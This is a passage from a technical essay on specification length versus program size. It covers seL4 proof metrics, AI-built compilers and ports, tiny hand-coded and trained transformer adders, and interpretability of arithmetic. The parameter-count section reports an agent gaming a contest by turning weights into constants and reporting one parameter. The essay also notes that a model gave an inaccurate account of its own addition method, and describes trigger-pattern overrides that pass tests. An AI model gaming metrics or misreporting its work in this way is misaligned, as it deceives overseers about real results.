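| CertiKOS | 1.4 | 6.5 | 95 | 22 |
| SeKVM | 1.7 | 3.8 | 24 | 45 |
| Ironclad | 3.5 | 7.0 | 33 | 50 |
| Unnamed system in Rust | 0.6 | 0.5 | 5 | 120 |
| Another unnamed system in Rust | 2.3 | 4.6 | 11 | 50 |

In four of the six systems, the specification is about half as long as the code. The ratios are rough because the systems use different specification and programming languages, and a line in one language can hold far more than a line in another. Still, these specifications are all much longer than the one line that defines sorting.

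A specification can also be short because it is incomplete. Heiser's example is again sorting. If the specification requires only an ascending list of the right length whose numbers all occur in the input, a function that turns [1, 0, 1] into [0, 0, 1] satisfies it. To exclude that function, the specification must also require each number to occur equally often in both lists. This makes the specification longer but does not change the code of a correct sorting function. Comparing the lengths of two specifications is therefore of little use unless they are equally complete.

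### Proofs grow faster than statements

The length of a proof measures the work of showing that code meets its specification. Staples, Jeffery and colleagues (2014) found in *Productivity for proof engineering* that the person-weeks required increase linearly with the number of lines of proof. The proof of seL4 took about 20 person-years. Heiser attributes 11 of those to work specific to seL4 and the rest to libraries that other projects can reuse.

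In *Empirical study towards a leading indicator for cost of formal software verification*, Matichuk, Murray and colleagues (2015) studied how the length of a proof depends on the statement being proved. They used 15,018 lemmas (intermediate results used to build large proofs), with about 215,000 lines of proof in total, from four parts of the seL4 verification and two other software proofs.

Matichuk (2018), in *Automation for Proof Engineering*, explains the measures. The size of a statement is the number of distinct defined terms needed to write it, including the terms in their definitions, the terms in those definitions, and so on. The length of a proof includes the proofs of all the lemmas it relies on within the same project. In all six projects, proof length grew roughly with the square of statement size. For seL4's invariants, the conditions that every kernel call must preserve, the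 best-fitting curve is

lines of proof ≈ 0.0433 s² − 4.40 s + 100,

where s is the size of the statement, leaving out definitions that the proof never uses. The main theorem has s = 949, for which the curve gives about 34,900 lines. The real proof has 32,214. For a statement half that size the curve gives about 7,800 lines, so doubling the statement makes the proof more than four times as long.

Matichuk explains informally that a verifier has to show that each of n properties still holds after each of k lines of code, which takes about n × k lines of proof. A larger system tends to have more of both. Heiser adds that if the square law holds, splitting a system into m independent modules would divide the proof effort by about m. He doubts that this would help with seL4, a microkernel in which almost everything depends on everything else.

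When Matichuk counted every term in a statement, the quadratic curve explained between 15 and 85 per cent of the variation in proof length, depending on the project. The fit was worst for the proof of confidentiality, where many lemmas mention large definitions that their proofs never use. Leaving unused definitions out of the count raised the range to between 69 and 94 per cent. But nobody knows which definitions a proof will use until it is finished, so the improved measure cannot forecast proof length.

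Blanchette, Haslbeck and colleagues, in *Mining the Archive of Formal Proofs*, later applied the same analysis to 215 collections of proofs. In 50 of them the curve explained more than 70 per cent of the variation, and in another 50 between 50 and 70 per cent. The rest fitted worse or had too few lemmas to test. The best fits were mostly proofs about software, but even among these the coefficient of s² ranged from 0.07 to 21.29. For large statements of equal size, the proof length predicted by one project's curve can therefore be about 300 times that predicted by another's.

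No rule for estimating the effort of verification could cover every program. Matichuk considers a short program which asserts that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is greater than 2. If the variables can be positive whole numbers of any size, proving the program correct is at least as hard as proving Fermat's Last Theorem, which took mathematicians more than 350 years. Conversely, a program with 100,000 lines of very complicated code can be trivial to verify if it returns before reaching any of them. Klein and colleagues make the same point with the Kepler conjecture and the four colour theorem. They hope for estimates only within classes of programs whose specifications are not mathematically deep and for which records of similar projects exist.

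In Fermat's case, the statement and the program are both short, but the proof is long. Difficulty is therefore separate from the size of the statement or the program. A programmer may need years to find a short implementation, or to become sure that it works.

### Short statements about the same kernel

A specification half as long as the code can contain mistakes of its own. Klein and colleagues therefore recommend proving shorter and more standard properties of it. Two examples are integrity, which means that no part of the system's state changes without authorisation to write to it, and confidentiality, which means that one component cannot read or infer information about another without authorisation. The group proved both for the abstract specification, which was much easier than proving them for the code directly, and then used the existing proof to show that they also hold for the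 code.

Matichuk's counts give a rough idea of how short such a property is. The theorem about the kernel's invariants has a statement size of 1,292 terms, and the theorem about integrity has 1,395. Both statements include the whole abstract specification and the invariants, so the definition of integrity adds only about a hundred terms. Confidentiality is a less clear example. Its theorem has 2,029 terms, partly because it has to describe whole sequences of execution.

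These properties are short because they leave out what the kernel is for. A kernel that never did anything would satisfy integrity and confidentiality as stated above, just as a function that always returns the empty list produces sorted output. The short statements are useful as checks, but no one could write seL4 from them alone.

The long specification has gaps too. The proof does not cover timing, so it does not rule out a program learning secrets by measuring how long operations take. It also assumes that the hardware behaves as modelled, and the model greatly simplifies devices and omits processor caches. The kernel's developers still had to deal with timing, devices and caches when they wrote the code.

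### Essential complexity and a changing world

In his 1986 essay *No Silver Bullet*, Frederick Brooks, who had managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, gave a general explanation of why software is large. He distinguished essential from accidental complexity. Essential complexity lies in the concepts a program has to get right: its data, the relations between them, its rules and all the special cases. Accidental complexity comes from the tools used to produce the program, such as a clumsy programming language or a machine with too little memory.

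Brooks used the distinction to predict that no single technique would make programmers ten times as productive within a decade. If accidental work is less than nine tenths of the total, removing all of it gives less than a tenfold gain, and he thought better languages had already removed most of it. He also thought much of the essential complexity was arbitrary, because software has to conform to institutions and other systems that different people designed at different times. A payroll program has a short purpose, "pay each employee the right amount", but the program is long, mainly because tax law, pension schemes and employment contracts determine what that amount is.

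In their 2006 paper *Out of the Tar Pit*, Ben Moseley and Peter Marks disputed the proportions. They counted as essential only what the users' problem requires, and argued that most of the complexity in large systems is accidental and comes chiefly from how programs store and update their state. Neither side measured how much of the complexity is accidental. seL4's abstract specification is 58 per cent as long as its code. If we take the specification as the essential part, that would leave little room for a tenfold reduction. But seL4's designers had already left out of the kernel whatever could run outside it, so most software probably has more to cut.

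The line between accidental and essential complexity also depends on what the specification includes. Ten lines of code are enough if the task is only to sort, so most of the seven hundred lines in Python's sorting routine are accidental. Those lines are much closer to essential if the routine must also sort a million items quickly and exploit any order already present.

Meir Lehman, who studied how large programs grow, classified programs in 1980 by their relation to a specification. A formal statement completely determines what counts as correct for what he called an S-program, such as one that finds the lowest common multiple of two numbers. What he called an E-program, such as air-traffic control software, is part of the world it deals with. Its users judge it by whether it is satisfactory in use, and using it changes what people want from it. Lehman put chess programs in between, because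 the rules of chess are exact but a practical program has to approximate. He argued that an E-program must keep changing to remain useful, and that it becomes more complex unless someone works to prevent this.

If he is right, it makes little sense to ask how long an E-program's specification is without giving a date. The purpose of air-traffic control has not changed much in fifty years, but the requirements for its software have changed. This is true to some extent even of seL4, although a formal statement settles whether any given version is correct. The group has kept adding features, support for new hardware and proofs of new properties, and the proofs have grown from about 200,000 lines to more than 600,000.

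### A compiler and a port, written by AI

AI systems now write long conventional programs from short requests. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini, Anthropic, February 2026) describes an experiment in which 16 copies of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote a C compiler from scratch in Rust. It had to be able to compile the Linux kernel. After nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of $20,000, they had produced 100,000 lines of code that can build Linux 6.9 for three processor families. The compiler is ordinary source code and runs without Claude.

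The one-sentence request, whose result would fill about 2,000 pages, is only a small part of the specification. "C" refers to a language whose official standard is several hundred pages long. "Capable of compiling the Linux kernel" means that the compiler must handle millions of lines of existing source code, which also rely on extensions to C from GCC, the compiler Linux developers have traditionally used.

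GCC also served as a reference during the work. Carlini's test script compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and the rest with the new compiler. If the resulting kernel failed, the fault was in the new compiler's files, and the agents could narrow it down from there. *Sixteen Claude AI agents working together created a new C compiler* quotes Carlini as saying that the program checking the agents' work must be nearly perfect, "otherwise Claude will solve the wrong problem". The tests were in effect the specification, so any gap in them was a gap in the specification. Claude's training supplied a further part of it, because that training covered a great deal about C and how compilers work, though how many lines this would take to write down is unknown.

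The AI's compiler is shorter than GCC, which has millions of lines, but the two do not solve the same problem. GCC supports more languages and many more processors, and it does much more to make programs fast. Programs compiled with the AI's compiler ran more slowly than those compiled with GCC, even with GCC's optimisations turned off.

Willison (2026) summarises Chris Lattner's review of the compiler. Lattner, who created the programming language Swift and LLVM, a widely used compiler framework, thinks AI coding automates implementation, so design matters more. He also thinks rewriting or translating existing programs is becoming work for AI.

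The port of Bun in July 2026 was a translation of this kind. Bun runs JavaScript programs outside a web browser. Its developers had written it in Zig, and AI rewrote it in Rust, again from short instructions. An instruction to port a program can be short because it points to a complete implementation. The Zig code defined almost everything the Rust code should do, bugs included. Bun's tests are mostly JavaScript and TypeScript programs, so they can run against either version and reveal differences. Node.js, an older program for the same purpose, is another reference because Bun aims to be compatible with it.

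Bun's port started with far more of its design already decided than the compiler did, though the old Zig code did not settle everything. Safe Rust requires a program to make explicit which part of it owns each piece of memory, while Zig leaves this to the programmer's judgement. For the compiler, existing material determined mainly the behaviour, and the agents had to find an internal structure that produced it.

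Both requests are short because, like `sorted(x)` in Python, they refer to things that already exist. Neither case shows how much a person would have to write without tests, a reference program or a model with prior knowledge of the subject.

Neither case shows whether AI writes longer code than people do. In *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (2025), Domenico Cotroneo and colleagues compared more than 500,000 samples of Python and Java. They found that the AI's code was generally simpler and more repetitive, with more unused constructs, while the human code was more structurally complex. The models were ChatGPT, DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen-Coder, all much weaker than the ones that wrote the compiler. The samples were also single functions, so the results are weak evidence about the length of whole programs, which depends heavily on whether the author reuses code or repeats it.

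### Whether a detailed specification is already code

In *specification-driven development*, people write and maintain a specification in ordinary language and have an AI model write the code. GitHub and Amazon released tools for this in 2025, and by 2026 programmers were arguing about how much work it saves.

Critics point out that a program has to do something definite in every case, so the model has to guess when the specification does not settle a case. A specification that left nothing to guesswork would have to cover every case in language that allows only one reading, and it would then already be a program. The web comic CommitStrip joked about this in 2016, with a programmer explaining that "code" is the term for a specification precise enough to generate a program.

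Edsger Dijkstra had criticised the related hope of programming in ordinary language in a late-1970s note called *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"*. He held that formal notation is useful because a few simple rules exclude many kinds of nonsense that are almost impossible to avoid in ordinary language. He argued that people instructing machines in English would still need to be exact, and would find it harder. He cited the history of mathematics, which in his account stagnated while it relied on words and advanced once it had symbols.

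The seL4 executable specification supports the critics, since it came from a working program and resembles the C code function by function. The abstract specification partly supports them because, although it is shorter than the code, it still has 4,900 lines, and writing it required a formal language.

A specification can determine a program's behaviour without determining the program, and the argument confuses the two. The one-line condition for sorting determines the output for every list of integers, but it does not get longer when the sorting method does. A specification can also leave part of the behaviour open because nobody minds which result they get. For example, someone who asks for a factor of a number may accept any factor. As in the earlier argument about short checkers and long searches, the text needed to recognise a right answer can be far shorter than any practical program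 for finding one.

How much a specification can save therefore depends on what makes the program long. It can omit the method that makes up much of a fast sorting routine or a factoring program, but much of a kernel or a payroll system consists of separate decisions about particular cases, and someone has to make each of them. Supporters of specification-driven development can reply that many of those decisions have conventional answers, which a competent model will supply as a competent colleague would. That works as long as the convention is what the user wanted. Where it is not, or where there is no convention, two runs of the model on the same specification may produce programs that behave differently, and the user has to notice the difference and add a line to the specification.

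## Experiments on small tasks: arithmetic and sorting, set by hand and learned

Addition has an exact specification and a method taught in school, so researchers can compare networks with hand-set weights to networks that learn their weights in training. Early in 2026 Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a machine-learning researcher, used the same prompt to ask two AI coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, to train the smallest transformer that adds two 10-digit numbers with at least 99 per cent accuracy. Claude Code's network had 6,080 parameters and Codex's had 1,644. Papailiopoulos then turned the task into AdderBoard, a public contest with separate tables for trained and hand-coded weights.

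By April 2026, the smallest network in the table of trained networks had 62 parameters, and the smallest hand-coded network had 10. The programmer Arseniy Zarechnev had also described a trained network with 57 parameters, which was not in the table. In October, an AI agent built an adder with five hand-set weights.

### The rules and the tests

On AdderBoard, a network must output the answer one digit at a time, and each digit becomes part of the input for the next. The code around the network must be generic, so that the same code with different weights could do a different task. For networks in the trained table, the training algorithm must be generic too.

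The contest's script tests a network on 10,000 random pairs and ten chosen ones, which include the longest carries. In 9,999,999,999 + 1, for example, a carry starts in the units and runs through all the other places. This happens in only about one in two billion random pairs, because the units must add up to 10 or more and each of the other nine pairs of digits must add up to exactly 9. The pass mark is 99 per cent, so a network could get every long carry wrong and still qualify.

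A perfect test score does not rule out errors. If 10,000 random tests produce no mistakes, we can be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below about 0.03 per cent, but with 10²⁰ possible pairs, that would still allow 3 × 10¹⁶ wrong sums. In *Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization*, Back de Luca and Fountoulakis (2026) proved that a tiny amount of spare capacity can cause this problem. They studied circuits whose gates switch on when a weighted sum of their inputs reaches a threshold. One extra gate is enough to recognise a particular pattern in t of the input bits and override the answer for inputs with that pattern, leaving all other answers correct. There are 2ᵗ such patterns and each needs its own test, so ruling out all the faulty circuits takes at least 2ᵗ examples. For transformers, one extra attention head and six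 extra numbers per position have the same effect.

The theorem is about the worst case, but Back de Luca and Fountoulakis also trained transformers to recognise correct binary sums. Some made no errors in extensive checks but still made mistakes on a larger test set, often on different inputs from one another. The "100 per cent" in the contest is therefore accuracy on the inputs tested, which doesn't guarantee correctness on others. A hand-coded network is easier to trust, because its designer can explain why it works on every input.

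### Adding with five numbers

Adding two numbers requires pairing the digits with the same place value, adding each pair, and carrying. Papailiopoulos describes how a transformer does the pairing with attention and the arithmetic with its feed-forward units, which apply simple non-linear functions at one position at a time. The transformer passes the carry along by writing the answer digit by digit.

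The clearest example is the five-weight adder, which *Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) reports among the results of an AI research system. An agent running Claude Sonnet 5.5 designed the adder from the contest rules, without training it, in eight minutes and for $1.05.

The two numbers are written with the units digit first and a zero at the end, so each takes up 11 places. The network represents position as an angle that goes once round a circle every 11 places, so digits with the same place value have the same angle in both numbers and in the answer. One attention head averages the two digits to be added next, and a weight of 2 turns the average into their sum.

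The other head works out the carry from the pair before. Let s be the sum of that pair and o the digit that the network wrote for it. If the pair produced a carry, s − o is 9 or 10. If it did not, s − o is 0 or −1. The network computes a third of this difference and compares it with 1.5, which gives a carry c of 1 or 0. It then scores every possible next digit k by

cos(2π(a + b + c − k)/10),

and writes the digit with the highest score. The cosine is largest when k equals a + b + c, or differs from it by exactly 10.

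To add 57 and 68, the network first adds the units, 7 + 8 = 15, and writes 5. It then computes s − o, where s is the sum of the column's two digits without any carry and o is the digit written. Here s − o is 15 − 5 = 10, which means a carry, so the tens add up to 5 + 6 + 1 = 12 and the network writes 2. For the tens, s − o is 11 − 2 = 9, which also means a carry, so the hundreds add up to 0 + 0 + 1 = 1 and the network writes 1. Read backwards, the digits are 125.

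The five parameters are the angle 2π/10, the weight of 2, the threshold, and two large numbers that make the attention and the threshold sharp. The network got all 10,010 sums right on each of three test sets. Ganesan submitted it to the contest and reports that the earlier record was 10 parameters under a strict count, or 6 under a disputed one.

An earlier hand-coded adder with 36 parameters never carries. Its designer, listed on the board as alexlitz, explains it in *Building a Minimal Transformer for 10-digit Addition*. The adder's attention weights shrink tenfold with each step along the number, which multiplies every digit by the right power of ten, so the network holds the entire sum as one quantity. It then repeatedly writes the largest digit that fits and subtracts that digit's place value. For 57 + 68, it holds 125, writes 1 and has 25 left, writes 2 and has 5 left, then writes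 5.

### A trained adder with 57 parameters

*MicroAdder* (Zarechnev 2026, with Claude as co-author) starts from another contestant's trained network of 242 parameters and shrinks it in twelve steps. Every version got all 10,010 test sums right. The paper accounts for every parameter, though Zarechnev, who published the code under the name evindor, calls it a weekend project.

| Part of the network | Parameters | What it does |
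|---|---|---|
| Digit embedding | 3 | Represents the ten digits as points on a circle |
| Two special positions | 6 | Mark the equals sign and the final carry |
| Attention routing | 13 | Determines which positions exchange information |
| Attention output | 10 | Passes on what attention has collected |
| First feed-forward layer | 10 | Detects carries, with two units |
| Shared matrix | 10 | Does three separate jobs |
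| Normalisation | 5 | Rescales the numbers at three points |

A network first turns each digit into a short list of numbers, called its *embedding*. With two numbers per digit, a table of embeddings would take 20 parameters. Zarechnev's network computes them from three:

embedding of d = (A cos(s + d·t), A sin(s + d·t)).

Training set the radius A, the starting angle s and the step t. The ten digits ended up 7.7 degrees apart on an arc of about 69 degrees. To write a digit, the network compares its final result with these ten points and picks the best match. In the five-weight adder, the digits go all the way round the circle, so 9 is next to 0 and sums above 9 wrap round automatically. With a 69-degree arc, the rest of the network has to do the wrapping.

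The two feed-forward units act as soft thresholds that detect carries. With only one unit, the network got 60 per cent of the digits right. Zarechnev gives two accounts of where the carry comes from. The introduction describes carry lookahead, in which the network works out the carry from the digits of the two inputs. But in discussing the results, Zarechnev says that forcing the network to reuse weights led it to pass the carry along through the answer digits it had already written. The second account fits the order of the digits better, because the network has already written the lower digits of the answer by the time it needs them.

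### Getting the training to work

At first, training produced a correct adder from only about one random starting point in ten. To remedy this, Zarechnev showed the network many more sums with carries. They made up 80 per cent of the examples at the start, and their share fell steadily to zero between steps 15,000 and 45,000. An earlier schedule had removed these sums as soon as accuracy passed 90 per cent. Accuracy then dropped, the schedule restored the sums, accuracy rose, and the cycle repeated.

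Zarechnev says that the new schedule raised the success rate to 100 per cent of random seeds. That figure comes from three successful seeds out of three, for a version with 74 parameters. Zarechnev reports one seed for the 57-parameter network.

*Understanding Addition in Transformers* (2023) had already described the same difficulty in a network for 5-digit sums. The network was trained on about 1.5 million of the ten billion possible examples, and long carries were so rare among them that the researchers added more examples with long carries.

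The order of the digits also matters. *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* (2023) compared the usual order with the reverse. Networks that wrote the answer from the left needed more training examples as the numbers got longer, while networks that started with the units needed about as many regardless of length. The leftmost digit of a sum can depend on every digit of the numbers being added, but the units digit depends only on their two units digits. The specification "add these two numbers" is the same either way, and someone who already knows how addition works chooses the easier format.

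In a typical run, Zarechnev's networks got 50 to 70 per cent of the digits right during the first 20,000 steps, but almost no complete sums. Over the next few thousand steps, the share of correct sums rose to more than 90 per cent. Researchers call such late, sudden success on unseen inputs *grokking*.

### The gap between what fits and what training finds

A hand-coded network proves that its number of parameters is enough for the task. If trained networks need more, the difference comes from having to find the weights by training. Zarechnev compared a trained network of 57 parameters with hand-coded networks of 36 to 40, and reported a ratio of 1.43 to the largest. The ratio is 5.7 to the 10-parameter network on the April board and 11.4 to Ganesan's five-parameter network.

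These ratios depend as much on the effort people have put in as on training. The smallest known trained adder shrank from 1,644 parameters to 57 within months, a factor of about 29, while the task stayed the same. Papailiopoulos's page still mentions a "parameter cliff" at about 800, below which several researchers saw accuracy collapse. Seventeen of the 19 trained networks on the April board are below it, so the cliff was evidently a property of the early designs. Each ratio also compares two upper bounds, either of which could fall again.

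Zarechnev narrowed the gap partly by copying a trick from a hand-coded network with 40 parameters, which saved 11 parameters. Zarechnev made other savings by examining a trained network, finding weights that were close to zero or to one another, and building that pattern into the next version. The process was hard to predict. Three parts of the network could share one set of normalisation weights in the smaller versions, but not when the network was slightly larger.

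There are also reasons to expect some gap between hand-set and learned models. *181-parameter transformer-like models for 10-digit addition* estimates that about ten parameters should be enough in theory. In practice, according to the post, training has trouble finding weights as different in scale as 0.01, 0.1 and 1, and some units may get stuck at an output of zero. Alexlitz doubts that training could find the 36-parameter design, because its very large outputs would make training unstable.

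Hand-coded and learned sizes can be compared for addition only because people know how to add. Alexlitz writes, "I can hand code this one but not the one for writing poetry." For a task like writing poetry, there is no hand-coded size to compare with, and a factor measured on addition gives no basis for guessing one. The tasks in these experiments are also a biased sample, because researchers choose tasks for which they already know a short method.

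### What a parameter count leaves out

Parameter counts understate how much information it takes to describe these networks, and contestants have an incentive to maximize the difference. AdderBoard does not count fixed position encodings. Zarechnev's 57-parameter network uses one with constants such as 3.5 and 0.15, which an earlier version had learned as 3.56 and 0.17. Fixing these constants in advance reduced the count by four, but the code still has to contain them.

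The contest also counts a weight only once, however many times the network uses it. The shared matrix in the table above has ten parameters but replaces three matrices. The instruction to reuse it and the shape of the network are both part of the program.

Alexlitz's adder shows how much such choices can change the total. It has 95 parameters if every non-zero weight counts, and 36 if weights that only copy a value are excluded. Alexlitz also published a version of the code, *TinyAdder*, labelled "9-parameter", and admits in it to pushing the rules. When Ganesan's system tried to get below five parameters, an agent turned four of the weights into constants in the Python code and reported one parameter. Under Ganesan's stricter count, the total was still five. Under the rules of a rival contest, set out in Paradigm's *About the Addition Competition*, frozen weights and most stored constants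 count as parameters.

A network's size depends on the precision of its parameters as well as their number. Alexlitz's network holds an 11-digit sum in a single number, and ordinary 32-bit numbers keep only about seven digits, so it needs 64 bits for each. Without compression, its 36 parameters take 2,304 bits, more than the 1,824 bits that Zarechnev's 57 parameters take at 32 bits each. With unlimited precision, the parameter count would not measure size, because one parameter with enough digits could hold the complete table of answers.

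The weights of these networks probably take fewer bits to describe than the code. A compact Python definition of a transformer takes at least several thousand bits. School addition takes about ten lines, or some 2,000 bits by the same rough estimate as for insertion sort, and works for numbers of any length. The contest shows that a trained network can be tiny, but people did much of the work of making it small, and what they learned is now in the architecture, which isn't counted in the network's size.

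### Modular addition when size is not squeezed

Most researchers give a network far more parameters than its task needs and then study how it uses them. A common task is modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a clock face. For example, 9 + 5 = 2 modulo 12.

*Beyond Quadratic Loss* (2026) uses a one-layer transformer with 211,456 parameters to add modulo 53. There are only 2,809 possible pairs of inputs, and a table of all the answers would take about 16,000 bits. At 32 bits per parameter, the network takes 6.8 million bits, about 420 times as much. A network of this size could memorise its training examples.

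Neel Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, found that such a network memorises first and then learns a general method. They trained a network of the same type on 30 per cent of the sums modulo 113. It soon got all of those right and nearly all the others wrong. Thousands of training steps later, it started to get the others right too. By analysing its weights and activity, they found that it had learned trigonometry:

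1. It represents each number a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w is a multiple of 2π/113.
2. It combines the two numbers by the identity cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb), and the matching one for the sine.
3. It gives each possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), added up over five values of w.

The score is highest when c is the right answer. With only one value of w, the margin would be very small, because the cosine for the nearest wrong answer is 0.998. Different values of w give high cosines to different wrong answers, so adding the cosines for several values widens the margin.

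This is the formula in Ganesan's hand-coded adder, with 113 in place of 10 and without the carry. The agent that wrote the adder may have known Nanda's result from its training. Still, the hand-coded version of the formula takes only a handful of parameters, while the network that learned it has about 227,000.

Nanda and colleagues also measured the trigonometric method as it formed. It had been growing for thousands of training steps before performance on unseen sums improved, so the change inside the network was much more gradual than the change in its scores. The sudden improvement came when the network lost what it had memorised. This depended on *weight decay*, a rule that pulls all the weights towards zero during training. It favours a method that needs smaller weights over a table of memorised answers, which is one example of training's general tendency to find simple solutions.

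Other networks learn a different method, which Ziqian Zhong and colleagues (2023) described in *The Clock and the Pizza*. They called Nanda's method the clock, because it adds angles as if turning a clock's hands. In the pizza method, the network finds the midpoint between the points for a and b on the circle. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the line identifies the answer. These lines cut the circle into slices, like a pizza. If a and b are on opposite sides of the circle, the midpoint is the centre, which does not identify the answer. Networks get round this by using several circles with different values of w.

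Although the specification was the same in every case, the method a network learned depended on settings such as its width and how much it could use attention. Some networks ran several imperfect copies of a method in parallel. Gavin McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the clock and pizza methods are two versions of one more abstract method. If they are right, training is more consistent than it looked, though the weights that implement the method still differ.

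### How language models add

Sums appear in a language model's training only as part of the text it learns to predict, and the model has to do them with the same weights it uses for everything else.

Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They found two sets of steps that run in parallel. One estimates the size of the answer, while the other uses only the last digits and what amounts to a memorised table, in which 6 and 9 give a number ending in 5. Together they give 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it instead described the school method of carrying the 1.

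The part that handles 6 and 9 was also active in texts that contained no written sum, for instance when the model had to predict the year of a journal volume from its number. This makes it difficult to say how many of the model's parameters should count as part of addition. The evidence is also limited, because the researchers studied a simplified replacement for the model and said that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

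*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark, 2025) reports that three mid-sized models add by a method close to the clock. The models represent a number as a point on a helix, with one part that grows steadily and others that circle with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. To add, they combine the helices for a and b into the helix for a + b. The circle with period 10 encodes the last digit, and the steady part encodes the size. Experiments that altered these representations inside the models showed that the answers depended on them.

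In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues found that a small share of a model's units each respond to a simple pattern, such as an answer between 150 and 180 or an even first number. Each unit raises the scores of the answers that fit its pattern, and the right answer gets the most support. They called this a "bag of heuristics", meaning that the model neither uses a single method nor has memorised all the answers.

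The two findings may describe the same thing at different scales. A unit that responds to even numbers reads a circle with period 2, and one that responds to a range reads the part of the helix that rises steadily with the number. Either way, the models work quite differently from the ten-line program. Networks trained only on addition can work more like the school method. The one in *Understanding Addition in Transformers* splits the task into parallel streams, one for each digit.

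All of this concerns short numbers. A language model is trained to predict text, where small sums are far more common than 10-digit ones, so a collection of rules that works for small numbers may be good enough. The model's method for adding is better evidence of what training on text produces than of how large an adder has to be.

### Learned sorting

Sorting has a one-line specification and many good hand-written methods to compare a trained system against. In *Strong Generalization and Efficiency in Neural Programs* (2020), Yujia Li and colleagues trained a network to control a sorting procedure. The network receives a little information about the current state, such as the result of a comparison, and chooses the next instruction rather than producing the sorted list itself. The researchers first trained it to imitate a hand-written algorithm, then rewarded it for using fewer instructions.

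The trained controller sorted lists of every length tested, including lists far longer than those in training, and used fewer operations than hand-coded algorithms such as quicksort. The transformers that sorted 16 numbers perfectly but often failed on longer lists had to handle the whole list inside the network. The controller instead chose from instructions that the researchers had designed so that each decision looks much the same whether the list has ten items or ten thousand. The operation count also leaves out the arithmetic that the network does to choose each instruction, which on an ordinary processor would take far more computation than it saves.

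*Faster Sorting Algorithms Discovered Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mankowitz et al., 2023) describes AlphaDev, a Google DeepMind system that used a trained network to search for short programs, adding one machine instruction at a time. Its program for sorting three items had 17 instructions, compared with 18 in the best human version tested. For five items, it had 42 instead of 46. Engineers added AlphaDev's routines to the C++ library of LLVM, a compiler framework, where they run as ordinary code without the network.

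Here, training helped find a smaller implementation than the hand-written one. The reward encouraged this by favouring fast programs, since short ones tend to be fast. Correctness was also much easier to establish than for the adders, because a program that only compares and moves items is correct for all numbers if it is correct for every possible order. Five items have only 541 possible orders, including ties.

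## Measurements of large networks: how much of their size the task requires

The program that trains a language model can be much shorter than the weights it produces. The shortest complete example is Karpathy's *microgpt* of February 2026, a 200-line Python program that trains a small GPT on 32,033 first names and then generates new ones, such as "karia". The model has 4,192 parameters and takes about a minute to train on a laptop. Karpathy lists how production models differ, including training on trillions of tokens (words and pieces of words) for months on thousands of processors, but he maintains that none of these differences alters the core algorithm.

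Kimi K2, whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in July 2025, has about a trillion parameters, some 240 million times as many as microgpt. Its training code is also longer than microgpt's 200 lines, mostly to make it run faster. But the length of the code has little to do with the size of the network. One line in microgpt sets the network's width to 16, and changing that number to 16000 would make the network enormous while adding only three characters to the program.

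### Weights that a program can reproduce

Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, argue that the compact description of a network is its architecture, training objective and learning rule, which fit on a few pages. They don't expect the trained weights to have such a short description, because most of the information in them comes from the world. Their example is what people know about balloons, such as that they are made of rubber or foil and that children and clowns often hold them. These facts don't follow from any general principle, so a system that uses them has to store them, and a payroll program is long for much the same reason.

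If a short program and a dataset reproduce a network's weights, the weights arguably add no complexity of their own. This is nearly true of microgpt. Karpathy's code fixes the random seed, and training uses only 1,000 of the names, one per step. The code and those names come to roughly 130,000 bits, while the weights take about 270,000 bits at Python's 64 bits per number. The Kolmogorov complexity of the weights is therefore at most about half their stored size.

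The objection fails for a large language model, because "run this code on this text" is a longer description than the weights once the text is included. Moonshot trained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens. Even if a compressor could reduce each token to 2 bits, the text would take 31 trillion bits, whereas the weights take about 8 trillion at 8 bits each.

The weights of a network that learns a game by playing against itself can be reproduced from the rules, the code and a random seed, without a dataset. This description takes a very long time to run, but it is short, so the weights are simple in Kolmogorov's sense. Much of their size comes from storing the results of computation, as in the minGPT sorter. Lillicrap and Kording treat Go as a task with no known compact solution, unlike tic-tac-toe, where three rules are enough never to lose. That is true only of descriptions a player could use.

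The size of a network and the complexity of what it does are also separate quantities. Ruffini (2016), in *Models, Networks and Algorithmic Complexity*, defines the efficiency of a network N that computes a function f as

K(f) / l(N),

where K(f) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the function and l(N) the length of the shortest program that specifies the network's architecture and weights. A network with disconnected units computes the same function less efficiently. Experiments can only put limits on either length.

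### Random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested how much a network can store. They took CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and replaced every label with a random one. A network with 1,649,402 parameters learned the random label of every training image. It got 9.78 per cent of new images right, about what guessing would give. Trained on the true labels, the same network got all the training images right and between 86 and 89 per cent of the new ones. On ImageNet, which has over a million images in 1,000 classes, another network learned 95.20 per cent of the random labels.

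A label chosen at random from ten classes carries log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits, so the 50,000 training labels of CIFAR-10 carry about 166,000 bits. The network must have stored all of this, since random labels contain no pattern. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d parameters can fit any labels for n examples of d numbers each. For CIFAR-10 that is about 103,000 parameters, and every network they tested on it had more than a million.

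These networks therefore had room for a complete table of answers, so we cannot tell from the parameter count alone whether a network trained on true labels has learned a table or a rule. Even a network trained on random labels learns more than a table. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) reports that such a network also learns properties of the images themselves, and that training on random labels can speed up later training on real ones.

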